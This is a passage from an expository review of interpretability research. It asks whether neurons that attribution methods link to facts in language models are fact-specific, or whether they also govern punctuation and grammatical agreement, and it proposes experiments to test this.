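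Setting a relation's 3,000 neurons to zero clearly lowered accuracy on the test facts for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The test facts had different subjects from the facts used in the search, so the neurons can't be specific to one fact. They could still be specific to an answer in some cases, because different subjects can share an answer, as when many stars belong to the same constellation.

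The number of neurons that matter varies widely between relations. In the smaller model, switching off 50 neurons lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, the model still answered about 20% correctly after losing 50,000. The effect also builds up across neurons. Liu and colleagues found 103 test questions that the model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off, but not with the top 3,000 switched off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of these questions, so most of the failures depended on losing both groups together.

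Relations also share neurons. In the smaller model, 2,053 of the 3,000 neurons for a person's father are also among those for a person's mother, partly because the two sets of questions are about many of the same people. The lists for occupation and for position in a sport share 297 neurons, whereas two random groups of that size would share about 11. Liu and colleagues link much of the sharing to the kinds of things a relation connects. For example, the relations for a company's chief executive and its headquarters both start from a company.

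Sharing neurons didn't reliably predict which relations would lose accuracy. Switching off the neurons for constellations lowered accuracy on which continent a landmark is in, perhaps because both involve location. But in the smaller model, removing the neurons for five of the eleven other relations improved accuracy on people's mothers. A neuron selected for one relation can therefore help or hinder the prediction of another.

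These results are evidence against the idea that every neuron involved in recall belongs to a single fact. They are weaker evidence on whether the neurons matter only for facts, because all the tests were questions about facts and used the same templates as the questions in the search. A neuron that responds to the phrase "The CEO of" would therefore pass as a neuron for the relation. But when Liu and colleagues translated the questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, switching off the neurons found with English questions lowered accuracy on most relations in those languages too, which suggests that the neurons don't just respond to English phrasing.

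When Liu and colleagues switched off 50,000 neurons for the company headquarters relation, accuracy on all twelve relations fell close to zero. They suggest that some of these neurons may be necessary for generating any text. If so, those neurons aren't specific to facts even in the weak sense. But 50,000 is about 6% of the neurons, far more than attribution selects for a fact.

### Neurons for a person or place

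A neuron might also be specific to the subject of a fact. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond to one person, place or other entity whatever the text says about it. They used 200 well-known entities and prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each entity, they chose the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

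They then multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number, which reverses its contribution. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had an effect specific to their entity and didn't destabilise the model. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models.

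This is better evidence of a narrow effect than the preprint's averages, because Yona and colleagues checked each entity separately and the model could still continue the prompt fluently. Fluent text requires grammar, so the neurons evidently aren't essential to grammar in general. But a fluency check could easily miss a smaller effect, such as a change in the probability of "those" from 0.80 to 0.70. The test can also exaggerate how much the model normally depends on a neuron, because multiplying by −3 adds three times the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction, while setting the neuron to zero only removes that contribution.

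Some of the neurons may be closer to word detectors. The neuron for Madrid is also the one for Atlético de Madrid, a football club, and the neuron for Troy is also the one for Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search measured activation at that word. But the search also mostly returned the same neuron for Obama when Yona and colleagues misspelled or rephrased his name, and the same neuron for Paris across several languages, so those two neurons can't be responding to only one exact string of letters.

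### Neurons that follow the wording

The strong version of exclusive effect fails if a neuron matters for several facts. A different problem arises if rewording a question changes which neurons the fact depends on. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and two LLaMA models for a large share of the 27,610 ParaRel facts they tested.

They set a lenient standard for consistency, calling a fact inconsistent only if fewer than 10% of its neurons appeared for more than one wording. For the inconsistent facts in GPT-2, an average of 3% of the neurons did. Using a second threshold, which an algorithm set separately for each batch of data, they classified 59% of the facts in GPT-2, 79% in LLaMA2 and 77% in LLaMA3 as inconsistent. Some facts were inconsistent at every threshold they tried, from 4% to 80%.

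To check that the differences mattered, Chen and colleagues suppressed and amplified several groups of neurons. A question's own neurons strongly affected its answer. For inconsistent facts, the neurons shared by the other wordings had a much weaker effect, even though those wordings express the same fact. They concluded that, for these facts, the neurons are specific to the question rather than the fact.

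They also tried to erase inconsistent facts by zeroing the weights of every neuron found for any wording. In GPT-2, this raised the score for carrying the erasure over to other wordings from 0.09 to 0.60. But the score for leaving unrelated questions unaffected fell from 0.97 to 0.70, and perplexity on Wikipedia passages roughly tripled. In LLaMA3, perplexity about doubled.

The perplexity results bear on the weak version of exclusive effect, because ordinary text includes function words, endings and punctuation as well as names and dates. They suggest that the neurons together matter for much more than the fact in question. But erasing more neurons probably does more damage whatever the neurons do, and Chen and colleagues don't report perplexity after erasing the same number of random neurons. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so it can't show whether predictions of grammar got worse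 or only predictions of names.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found a similar dependence on the format of the question. They compared open questions, gaps to fill, multiple-choice questions and statements to verify, among other formats, in four models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a filter to pick out a small set of neurons and attention heads (the units of the attention part) that passed three tests:

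- Necessity: the model loses the answer when they set these components to zero.
- Sufficiency: the model recovers the answer from a prompt with the subject's name blanked out when they restore the components' original activations.
- Specificity: neither change has much effect on other facts in the same format, or on the same fact in other formats.

For countries' official languages in the smaller OLMo-2 model, setting the components to zero lowered accuracy on the intended fact and format by 29% to 89%. It lowered accuracy by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Restoring the components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by blanking out the name.

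The training explicitly rewarded separation, so the result shows that separate sets exist, but not that the model has only one set for each format. The result also qualifies the finding of Chen and colleagues, because it shows that a search designed to find components that carry over between wordings can succeed. Elhelo and colleagues trained each filter on five wordings and tested it on two new ones in the same format. They tested specificity on other facts and formats, but not on sentences in which grammar determines the missing word.

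### Why dependence on wording leaves room for syntax

The vector that reaches the blank carries information about the subject and the relation, but also about the surrounding words and the kind of word that should come next. As a simplification, suppose the vector is the sum of a part f that depends on the fact and a part s that depends on the sentence's form. A neuron with key k then has the activation

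m = gelu(f · k + s · k)

Suppose f · k is 1.5 for the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor. If s · k is 1.0 for one wording and −2.0 for another, the activation is about 2.5 for the first and −0.15 for the second. The neuron is nearly off for the second wording, even though the fact's contribution is the same. A different fact with an f · k of 0.5 would still give an activation of about 1.4 with the first wording. Attribution could select this neuron for both facts, and its response would combine factual and linguistic information.

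Chen and colleagues found that attention affects which neurons become active. When they reduced the largest attention scores for a question, the activations of that question's neurons fell sharply, while those of random neurons and neurons for other wordings changed much less. Attention carries both factual and grammatical information to the blank, so the question's neurons could be responding to either or both.

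Dependence on wording isn't yet evidence of syntax, however. In Chen and colleagues' example, "has the position of mayor" becomes "holds the position of mayor", which changes the verb but not the construction. A neuron that responded only to the construction would be active for both, so the neurons that differ must be responding at least partly to vocabulary. Many of ParaRel's rewordings are substitutions of this kind, and Chen and colleagues didn't analyse them separately from changes in construction.

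An experiment could separate them by crossing two facts with two constructions that use the same main words:

| | "The capital of X is __" | "X's capital is __" |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Dublin | Dublin |
| Azerbaijan | Baku | Baku |

A neuron that attribution finds in both Irish prompts and neither Azerbaijani one responds to the country or its capital. If it appears for both countries but in only one column, it responds to the construction. A neuron found in just one of the four cells depends on the combination of country and construction. Neurons found in all four could respond to the relation, to the need for a city's name or to a blank at the end of a sentence. Telling these apart requires sentences whose missing token isn't a fact.

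## Neurons that predict the punctuation at the end of a sentence

A full stop is a good test case for knowledge attribution because no fact about the world determines it. However, no published study appears to have run the method with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark as the answer. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from researchers who found punctuation neurons while looking for something else.

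The method would allow such a test. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used the same integral, with single letters as the answers, to find neurons that help a model spell out its tokens. It kept the top 1% of neurons for each letter position and also called them knowledge neurons.

### How to run the test

Dai and colleagues varied the wording and held the fact constant, so that refining would select for the fact. To select for a full stop, one would hold the mark constant and vary everything else:

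- She went home__
- The bridge opened in 1932__
- Most owls hunt at night__

When the full stop is the answer, refining would remove any neurons that respond to owls or bridges. The last step is to suppress the remaining neurons and measure how much this changes the model's predictions of full stops in new sentences, grammatical choices such as "those", and factual answers such as "Dublin".

Besides the punctuation mark, the three sentences still share other properties. They are all statements, complete, and have the blank at the end, so a neuron that responds to any of these properties would also pass.

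Another problem is that the full stop is one of the most common tokens in English, so a neuron could raise its probability slightly everywhere without responding to the sentence. Niu and colleagues ran the search on determiners such as "this" and "these" and found that the patterns it localises also follow superficial cues, such as how often words occur together.

A full stop can also be so predictable that suppression hardly affects it. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the full stop's score before softmax and leaves every other token's score alone. Removing it divides the odds of a full stop by e, about 2.72, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

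| Probability with the neuron | Probability without it | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 2% |

The neuron changes the log of the odds by the same amount in both rows. A 2% drop for full stops would therefore not be evidence that their neurons matter less than those for facts, for which Dai and colleagues reported an average drop of 29%. Comparing changes in the log of the odds would avoid this problem.

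The layer where the neurons are found is also weak evidence. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) examined the output weights of neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differ only in their random starting weights. They found that neurons promoting a recognisable set of tokens, such as years, become more common from about the middle of the network upwards, and that neurons suppressing such sets become much more common at the very end. Upper-layer neurons are close to the output, so attribution is likely to find many of them for any target. Finding the neurons for full stops and for capitals near the top therefore wouldn't by itself show that the model treats the two alike.

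BERT's input includes the text on both sides of the blank. In "She went home__", a marker for the end of the input follows the blank, and little except a final punctuation mark fits there. If another sentence follows, its initial capital marks the boundary, at least in versions of BERT that distinguish capitals. A neuron could use either cue without processing the sentence before the blank.

GPT-2 predicts each token from only the text before it. The replication *knowledge-neurons* extends attribution to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, so the software for a left-to-right version of the experiment already exists. But in that version a full stop is only one of several good answers, since "She went home" could also continue with "and", "to" or "early".

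### Comparing a full stop with a question mark

A better test would compare two marks on matched sentences, such as "She went home__" and "Did she go home__". Both marks are common and both end a sentence, and the blank is in the same place. Instead of the probability of one mark, attribution would track

S = log P("?") − log P(".")

and a neuron's score would be the difference between S at the neuron's actual activation and S with the neuron at zero.

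Geva and colleagues' approximation shows why this helps. A neuron with activation m and value v multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by exp(m(e? − e.) · v), where e? and e. are the output vectors of the two marks. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and its value has a dot product of 0.5 with both marks, it makes each more likely by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged, so it scores zero. If the dot products are instead 0.5 for the question mark and −0.5 for the full stop, it multiplies the ratio by about 7.4. The comparison therefore removes general "end of sentence" neurons and keeps those that help to choose between the marks.

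Individual words could still give the answer away, because questions tend to start with words like "who" or "did". Some extra sentences would separate these cues from the type of clause:

| Sentence | Cue | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the race__ | "who" | ? |
| I know who won the race__ | "who" | . |
| Did she go home__ | verb before subject | ? |
| Had we left earlier, we would have caught the train__ | verb before subject | . |

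A neuron that promotes the question mark after any "who" would wrongly promote it in the second sentence, and one that only detects a verb before its subject would wrongly promote it in the fourth.

### Punctuation neurons that researchers discarded

The closest thing to a finding from knowledge attribution itself is a by-product of *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2025). Chen, Dejl and Toni wanted to find the neurons behind answers longer than one token, so they turned questions into multiple-choice form, had Llama-2-7B reply with only a letter, and ran an adapted version of attribution on that letter. One dataset had 552 exam questions from six school subjects, and the other had 600 factual questions across six languages.

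For each question, they listed the neurons that passed the same relative cut-off as in Dai and colleagues' published version. Some neurons appeared on the lists for very different questions, so they couldn't be what the model used to answer any particular one. Chen, Dejl and Toni dealt with them in two steps. They first multiplied each neuron's score by

log(number of lists / (number of lists containing the neuron + 1))

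With 552 lists, this weight is 5.6 for a neuron that appears on one list and about 1.2 for a neuron that appears on 30% of the lists. They then kept the 20 best neurons for each question and deleted "common neurons", those that appeared on more than 30% of the lists.

The paper gives no total for the common neurons. On average, 12.9 neurons remained per exam question and 15.2 per language question. If each question started with 20 neurons, about seven were common per exam question and about five per language question.

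To see what the common neurons do, Chen, Dejl and Toni calculated which tokens each one's output weights promote most. They print six examples:

| Layer and neuron | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|
| 30, 10075 | full stop, comma, colon, hyphen, brackets |
| 31, 2725 | "in", "and", "to", "for", "today", "at", "as" |
| 31, 5202 | "respectively", "while", "and" |
| 31, 10676 | names of months |
| 31, 5778 | "C" |
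| 31, 7670 | "B" |

Neuron 10075 seems to promote punctuation in general rather than sentence endings specifically. Its list of promoted tokens includes opening brackets and a hyphen, which can't end a sentence, and lacks the question mark and exclamation mark.

Removing the common neurons made the rest more specific but much weaker. The table compares the average change in the probability of the correct answer for the intended question and for unrelated questions. The figures are in an appendix to the paper's 2024 preprint.

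| Dataset and change | Common neurons kept: intended / unrelated | Common neurons removed: intended / unrelated | Ratio, kept → removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, neurons doubled | +919% / +328% | +77% / +18% | 2.8 → 4.4 |
| Exam questions, neurons set to zero | −59% / −34% | −28% / −5% | 1.8 → 5.6 |
| Language questions, neurons set to zero | −71% / −8% | −56% / +2% | 8.5 → 36.0 |

For exam questions, the common neurons accounted for at least half of the effect. The problem was worse with neither of the two steps. Chen, Dejl and Toni also ran a version of Dai and colleagues' method on the multiple-choice task. Zeroing the neurons it found lowered the correct answer's probability by 85.7% for the intended exam questions and 85.3% for unrelated ones. Those neurons had practically nothing to do with the particular question, but all the questions had to be answered with a letter.

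This is strong evidence that attribution can return neurons for the format of an answer. It is much weaker evidence about full stops, because the answer was always a letter and Chen, Dejl and Toni never measured the effect of neuron 10075 on its own. The prompts may even be why attribution returned that neuron, since each one includes an instruction to give a letter "followed by a period" and has a full stop after every option letter.

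It's also unclear how a neuron that promotes full stops could make "B" more likely. The neuron may have been suppressing full stops instead, because activations in Llama's gated layers can be strongly negative, and a negative activation reverses a neuron's effect. Making punctuation less likely where the model should write a letter would raise the probability of every letter, including the right one.

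### Groups of neurons for brackets and formatting

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together, without choosing a target in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages of web text, Wikipedia and mathematics. For each passage, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log probability of the model's own top prediction, ignored the sign, and kept the top five neurons per layer. This method resembles knowledge attribution but needs less computation, because it uses one gradient instead of twenty. They then grouped neurons that appeared in the same top-five list more often than expected from their individual frequencies.

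Each group had to pass three tests on new text, all within the same set of layers. First, zeroing the group had to change the model's prediction substantially. Second, zeroing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers also had to change it substantially, so that there was an effect for the group to account for. Third, zeroing everything in those layers except the group had to leave the prediction nearly intact. The second and third tests did not zero a few neurons that matter for almost any text.

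One group of 32 neurons closes brackets. After the code fragment "class Solution(object", the model gives a probability of 0.96 to the token "):". With the group switched off, it gives 0.92 to a colon alone, so it still predicts the colon but no longer closes the bracket. These neurons are in layers 0 to 8 of 32, far from the output. So punctuation neurons aren't confined to the top of a network, although the examples from Llama-2 might suggest they are.

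Shilov and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort 5,281 of the groups by what they do. Four of the eight classes are relevant here:

| Class | Share of groups | Share of the passages these groups explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

"Formatting" covers punctuation in ordinary prose, but also code, dates, prices, numbered lists and website templates. "Retrieval and computation" includes arithmetic and copying from earlier text, so factual recall is only part of its 3.7%. By these figures, small influential groups of neurons are more typical of set phrases and formatting than of facts.

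The comparison is somewhat biased against facts. Shilov and colleagues changed neurons only at the last token of each passage, so they would miss a fact the model retrieves earlier, for instance at the subject's name. They also note that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily. The groups explain some layers' contribution for only 10.3% of passages, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled members. The labels may also be wrong or too broad.

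Even this large study has no figure for punctuation at the end of a sentence. The instructions for the punctuation label list closing brackets, quotation marks, commas in lists and full stops after abbreviations, but not full stops that end sentences. A group for those full stops may exist under this label or another.

One of their side experiments scored neurons by the gap between the top two predictions instead of by the top prediction alone. The groups found this way explained 8.74% of passages, compared with 9.94% for the main method at the same scale. Scoring a contrast between two tokens therefore seems to work nearly as well as scoring one, which is encouraging for comparing full stops with question marks.

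### The neuron for "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is another convention that has little to do with facts, since it depends on the first sound of the next word. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, looked for the neurons responsible for this choice using the kind of paired comparison that a punctuation test needs.

Given a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, GPT-2 Large predicted "an" with a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" switched the prediction to "a". The researchers then ran the lemon version while restoring one neuron at a time to its activation from the apple version, a technique called activation patching. Restoring neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Restoring the whole feed-forward layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing to the recovery.

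A single pair of prompts could mislead, so Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relationship was noisy at lower activations, perhaps because other neurons promote "an" as well. The neuron's output weights also match "an" more closely than they match any other token. GPT-2 is rather bad at predicting "an", which was its top prediction about 1,500 times, though the word occurred 12,000 times.

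This single neuron clearly has a large effect on a writing convention, but that doesn't show that the neuron stores the convention. To predict "an", GPT-2 must already have inferred from the tree that "apple" is coming. Miller and Neo didn't trace how this information reaches the neuron.

Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but turning off the six neurons changes it to "crucial". In another test, they kept on only these six neurons and four of the neurons that matter for almost any text, and turned off everything else in the feed-forward parts of their layers. The model's predictions stayed nearly the same on 8,000 random passages ending in "an".

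These six neurons also expose a weakness in knowledge attribution. Shilov and colleagues switched off the rest of those layers' feed-forward neurons, then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured the shift in the predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing all six gave 4.56. Removing any one gave between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as removing none, because the others compensated. Knowledge attribution also scores neurons one at a time, so it could give every neuron in such a group a score close to zero. If full stops depend on a group like this, attribution might miss it.

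### Predicting a mark, detecting a mark and storing information at a mark

Researchers found neurons connected with punctuation long before the term "knowledge neurons" was used. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) mentions 2015 work on recurrent networks, an older design, in which single neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. But a neuron can be connected with punctuation without helping to predict it.

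In a left-to-right model, the position at which a neuron matters shows whether it predicts a full stop or detects one. In the text "She went home. Then", a neuron that predicts the full stop has to do so at "home", before the mark appears, while one that detects it is active at the mark itself or later.

The comma neuron that Gurnee and colleagues describe is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. In "bread, milk", it responds at "milk", two tokens after the point where GPT-2 would have to predict the comma. They then searched for similar neurons and found many that depend only on the previous token, mostly in layers 4 to 6. In one copy of GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons have close counterparts in the other copies, and the comma neuron is one of them. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it is evidence of how GPT-2 detects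 commas that have already appeared, not of how it predicts them.

The same study does include a neuron that affects the prediction of punctuation, by lowering the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons like this are most active when one of the tokens they suppress does come next, perhaps because they correct the model's confidence in a likely guess. Someone who looked only at activations could therefore mistake a neuron that suppresses brackets for one that promotes them. Dai and colleagues' attribution method would give such a neuron a negative score when a bracket is the answer, so the cut-off would remove it.

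*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) has a punctuation category that includes several features labelled as sentence-final full stops. These labels describe the text on which a feature is active, so they don't show that the feature makes a full stop more likely.

A model can also store other information at the position of a punctuation mark. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. After a given layer, they set to zero either the vectors at all full stops and question marks or the vectors at all other positions.

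In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation positions were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy. In layers 7 to 11, GPT-2 still answered well when almost everything except those positions was removed. The same held in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's. Part of the GPT-2 result may be due to position, because the question mark comes last in the example and a left-to-right model gives its answer from the last token.

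The full stops inside the puzzle are better evidence. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with the one from a different puzzle, then asked a question about that other puzzle. When they did this at layer 4, DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the other puzzle about 60% of the time, compared with just over 20% at earlier layers. The vector at the full stop evidently carried some of the first sentence's content. The swap had almost no effect on Gemma.

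These experiments changed whole vectors in the residual stream, so they don't identify any neurons. But they mean that a neuron active at a full stop could be processing the fact that Harry is tall. A neuron would count as a punctuation neuron only if it changed the probability of a punctuation mark.

### Is punctuation part of syntax?

The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg argued in *The Linguistics of Punctuation* (1990) that written text has its own grammar, separate from the grammar that combines words into clauses. On this view, a neuron that predicts full stops could follow strict rules and still have little to do with syntax in the usual sense.

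Of the two marks, the question mark is more closely tied to clause structure. "Who won the race" needs one and "I know who won the race" doesn't, because only the first has a question as its main clause. Writers can also put a question mark after a statement to show surprise, as in "She went home?" Still, a model that chooses correctly between the two marks on the matched sentences above must be using something close to clause structure.

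Syntax constrains the full stop much more loosely. It rules out a stop after "The capital of", but it allows "She went home. He stayed.", "She went home; he stayed." and "She went home, and he stayed." The choice among these is largely a matter of style. A model could predict full stops fairly well by learning that they are common and become more likely as a sentence gets longer.

One can separate length from completeness by crossing them, using a left-to-right model so that nothing after the blank gives the answer away:

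| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Short | She left | She and |
| Long | The man who lived beside the old station left | The man who lived beside the old station and |

If a neuron promotes the full stop in both complete sentences and in neither fragment, it responds to something like syntax. If it promotes the full stop only in the two long texts, it responds to length, and if it does so in all four texts, it may only reflect how common full stops are. Both fragments here end in "and", so a proper test would need many different endings to rule out a neuron that just responds to that word.

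### Which claims about specificity this evidence affects

The evidence is strongest against exclusive search, one of the four senses in which neurons might be specific to facts. Attribution and closely related methods also find neurons for option letters, brackets and the word after "an", and some of these groups are small and have large effects. These methods would probably find neurons for the full stop too, though nobody has shown this.

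The common neurons show that an unfiltered search for neurons linked to a fact can pick up ones that matter just as much for unrelated questions. But none of these studies tested whether a refined knowledge neuron affects punctuation.

The evidence is mixed on whether fact neurons and punctuation neurons are in separate places. After removing the common neurons, Chen, Dejl and Toni found the remaining ones mostly in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30, and their punctuation neuron is also in layer 30. The two sets share no neurons, but only because the procedure deleted any overlap. A large effect on a bracket or on "an" doesn't settle whether a neuron stores punctuation or syntax.

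## Neurons for grammatical agreement

Agreement is the best-studied test of whether knowledge attribution also finds neurons for syntax. Two words agree when the form of one depends on the other, as "those" depends on the plural "horses". Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to agreement in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and compared the results with those for facts. In BERT, they traced much of the choice between singular and plural determiners to two neurons, but suppressing these neurons rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred.

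### Turning a minimal pair into an attribution target

The sentences come from BLiMP, a benchmark that Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020 to test whether language models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. A program generated 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 points of English grammar, and English speakers checked them. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Niu and colleagues used 16 of the 67 tests, which cover three kinds of agreement:

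- Determiner and noun: "Carl cures those horses", not "that horses".
- Subject and verb: "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", not "haven't".
- Reflexive pronoun and the person it refers to: "Katherine can't help herself", not "himself".

In their main experiment, they blanked out the determiner, so the target for attribution in "Carl cures __ horses" is "those".

Refining needs many prompts with the same answer, so Niu and colleagues took each of the test's 283 combinations of determiner and noun, such as "those horses", and substituted it for the original pair in all 1,000 sentences. They then applied the cut-off and refining step from Dai and colleagues' published version to each combination, starting at 70% of the prompts.

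This design includes a control that Dai and colleagues' experiments lacked. Singular and plural combinations go into the same 1,000 sentences, so a neuron that responds to the full stop, or to the need for any determiner, should appear for both. A neuron that appears only for the plural combinations must depend on some feature of the plural noun or determiner.

### Two neurons for "this", "that", "these" and "those"

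The table shows, for five of the neurons, the share of combinations with each determiner in which the search selected that neuron. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 9 is the tenth of BERT's twelve layers.

| Layer and neuron | this | that | these | those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1094 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10, 2096 | 88% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 11, 1835 | 92% | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| 11, 2686 | 0% | 85% | 0% | 4% |
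| 11, 1723 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Neuron 1094 appeared for every plural combination and no singular one. Neuron 2096 appeared only for singular combinations, though not for all of them.

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text lists different figures for neuron 2096, 93% for "this" and 75% for "that", and Niu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The percentages for two other neurons also differ between the main text and the appendix, so a single misprint is unlikely. The two sets of figures may come from separate runs of the search.

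By these figures, neuron 1835 looks like a better candidate for the singular than neuron 2096. Niu and colleagues rejected neuron 1835 because it had strong scores for the few "these" combinations it appeared in. Suppressing it, alone or together with neuron 2096, also did not affect singular and plural words differently. The researchers therefore chose the "number neurons" from the search's candidates by testing the effects of suppression.

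Neurons 2686 and 1723 seem tied to individual words. The search selected 2686 mostly for "that" and never for "this", though both words are singular.

### Effects on words outside the search

If neuron 1094 matters for plural determiners in general, suppressing it should also affect words that weren't part of the search. A course tutorial, *Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, suppresses the neuron at the blank in "Raymond is selling __ sketches" and compares the probabilities of "this", "that", "these", "those", "the" and "some" before and after.

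Niu and colleagues did this with 24 words that can stand before a noun, and measured the change as

(p after − p before) / (the smaller of the two)

With this formula, doubling a probability counts as +100% and halving it as −100%, so a drop can exceed 100%. Niu and colleagues' conference poster shows changes of +316% for "this", +208% for "that", −124% for "these" and −158% for "those". Suppressing the plural neuron produces this pattern. "This" became 4.2 times as likely and "that" 3.1 times, while "these" fell to 45% of its original probability and "those" to 39%.

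Suppressing neuron 1094 also made "two", "both", "multiple", "several" and "various" significantly less likely, and made most singular words, such as "one" and "every", more likely. The probabilities of words that go with both singular and plural nouns, such as "the" and "my", changed much less. So the neuron's effect extends well beyond the two determiners used in the search that found it.

Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker effect, mostly in the opposite direction. Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT detects plurals more easily because its tokeniser often makes the plural ending a separate token.

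### Grammar or words that often occur together?

Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" significantly less likely, which doesn't fit a rule of grammar. "Scattered" isn't a plural word, and "scattered rioting" is grammatical, but the word's meaning makes it more common before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues saw smaller shifts of the same kind for other words, including "all" and "unified". "Sole", "single" and "unique" usually come before singular nouns, though "sole breadwinners" is grammatical.

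They concluded that only superficial cues, such as how often words occur together, can fully explain what the neurons do. They describe the two neurons on their poster as "not grammatical number KNs" (knowledge neurons).

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Suppression shows which words a neuron promotes, but not what activates it. Neuron 1094 could respond specifically to a plural noun after the blank and promote every word that tends to precede plural nouns. It would then detect a grammatical property but promote words by frequency. BERT's training would reward this, because "scattered" is a better guess before "villages" than before "village".

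Some evidence suggests that the neurons respond to more than a simple cue. Niu and colleagues repeated the search with irregular nouns ("those oases"), with an adjective in between ("these gray books") and with both. Each search found the same two neurons, so they can't depend only on a regular plural ending or on the word next to the blank. A stricter test would measure their activation before nouns whose form is misleading, such as "news", which is singular but ends in "s", and "people", which is plural but doesn't.

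### How similar are grammar and facts?

The number of neurons found can't show whether grammar is as localised as facts, because the procedure adjusts its threshold until two to five neurons remain. In the main determiner test, an average of 1.86 neurons passed the initial 70% threshold, so the procedure often had to lower it to reach the minimum of two. In a test with irregular nouns and adjectives, an average of 9.79 passed, so the procedure had to raise it.

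Niu and colleagues therefore also report how many neurons pass at 70%, the threshold at which the search stops, and a measure that needs no threshold, R². For each of n prompts, they take the attribution scores of all the neurons as one long vector and scale it to length 1. They put these vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its largest singular value, σ₁. The measure is

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

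σ₁² adds up how well the n vectors match the single direction that fits them best. If all the vectors are identical, each contributes 1, so σ₁² = n and R² = 1. If no two have anything in common, σ₁² = 1 and R² = 0. With only two prompts and no negative scores, R² is just the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For example, if three neurons score 0.3, 0.4 and 0 on one prompt and 0, 0.4 and 0.3 on another, R² is 0.64.

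R² fixes the problem with the count, but it measures consistency (whether prompts depend on the same neurons) rather than localisation in the usual sense (whether they depend on only a few). For example, R² would be 1 if the effect were spread over a thousand neurons that each had the same small score on every prompt.

In the main text, Niu and colleagues compare grammar and facts only in BERT, and find that the values are in the same range. The appendix also has figures for the other two models. The table gives the range for each group, with a simple average in brackets.

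| Model | R² for determiner agreement | R² for 34 factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 (0.60) | 0.21–0.87 (0.52) |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 (0.18) | 0.27–0.76 (0.55) |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.24–0.48 (0.36) | 0.16–0.80 (0.46) |

In BERT, grammatical agreement scores at least as high for consistency as the average fact. In GPT-2, every agreement test scores below the lowest-scoring factual relation. The claim that grammar and facts are equally localised therefore holds for BERT but not for GPT-2, and LLaMA-2 falls in between.

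The task may explain part of the gap. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 predict a word only from the words to its left, so the missing word has to be the noun ("Craig explored that grocery __"), and there are many more nouns than determiners to choose from. But BERT still scores 0.56 when the noun is missing, so the task can't explain all of GPT-2's low scores.

The table of factual relations also seems to contain an error. The relations are in alphabetical order, but the neuron counts for BERT and GPT-2 also appear to be sorted as text (1.5, 10.5, 14.9, and later 2.0), so the counts are probably no longer matched to the right relations. That wouldn't affect the ranges or averages, but the figures for individual relations are unreliable.

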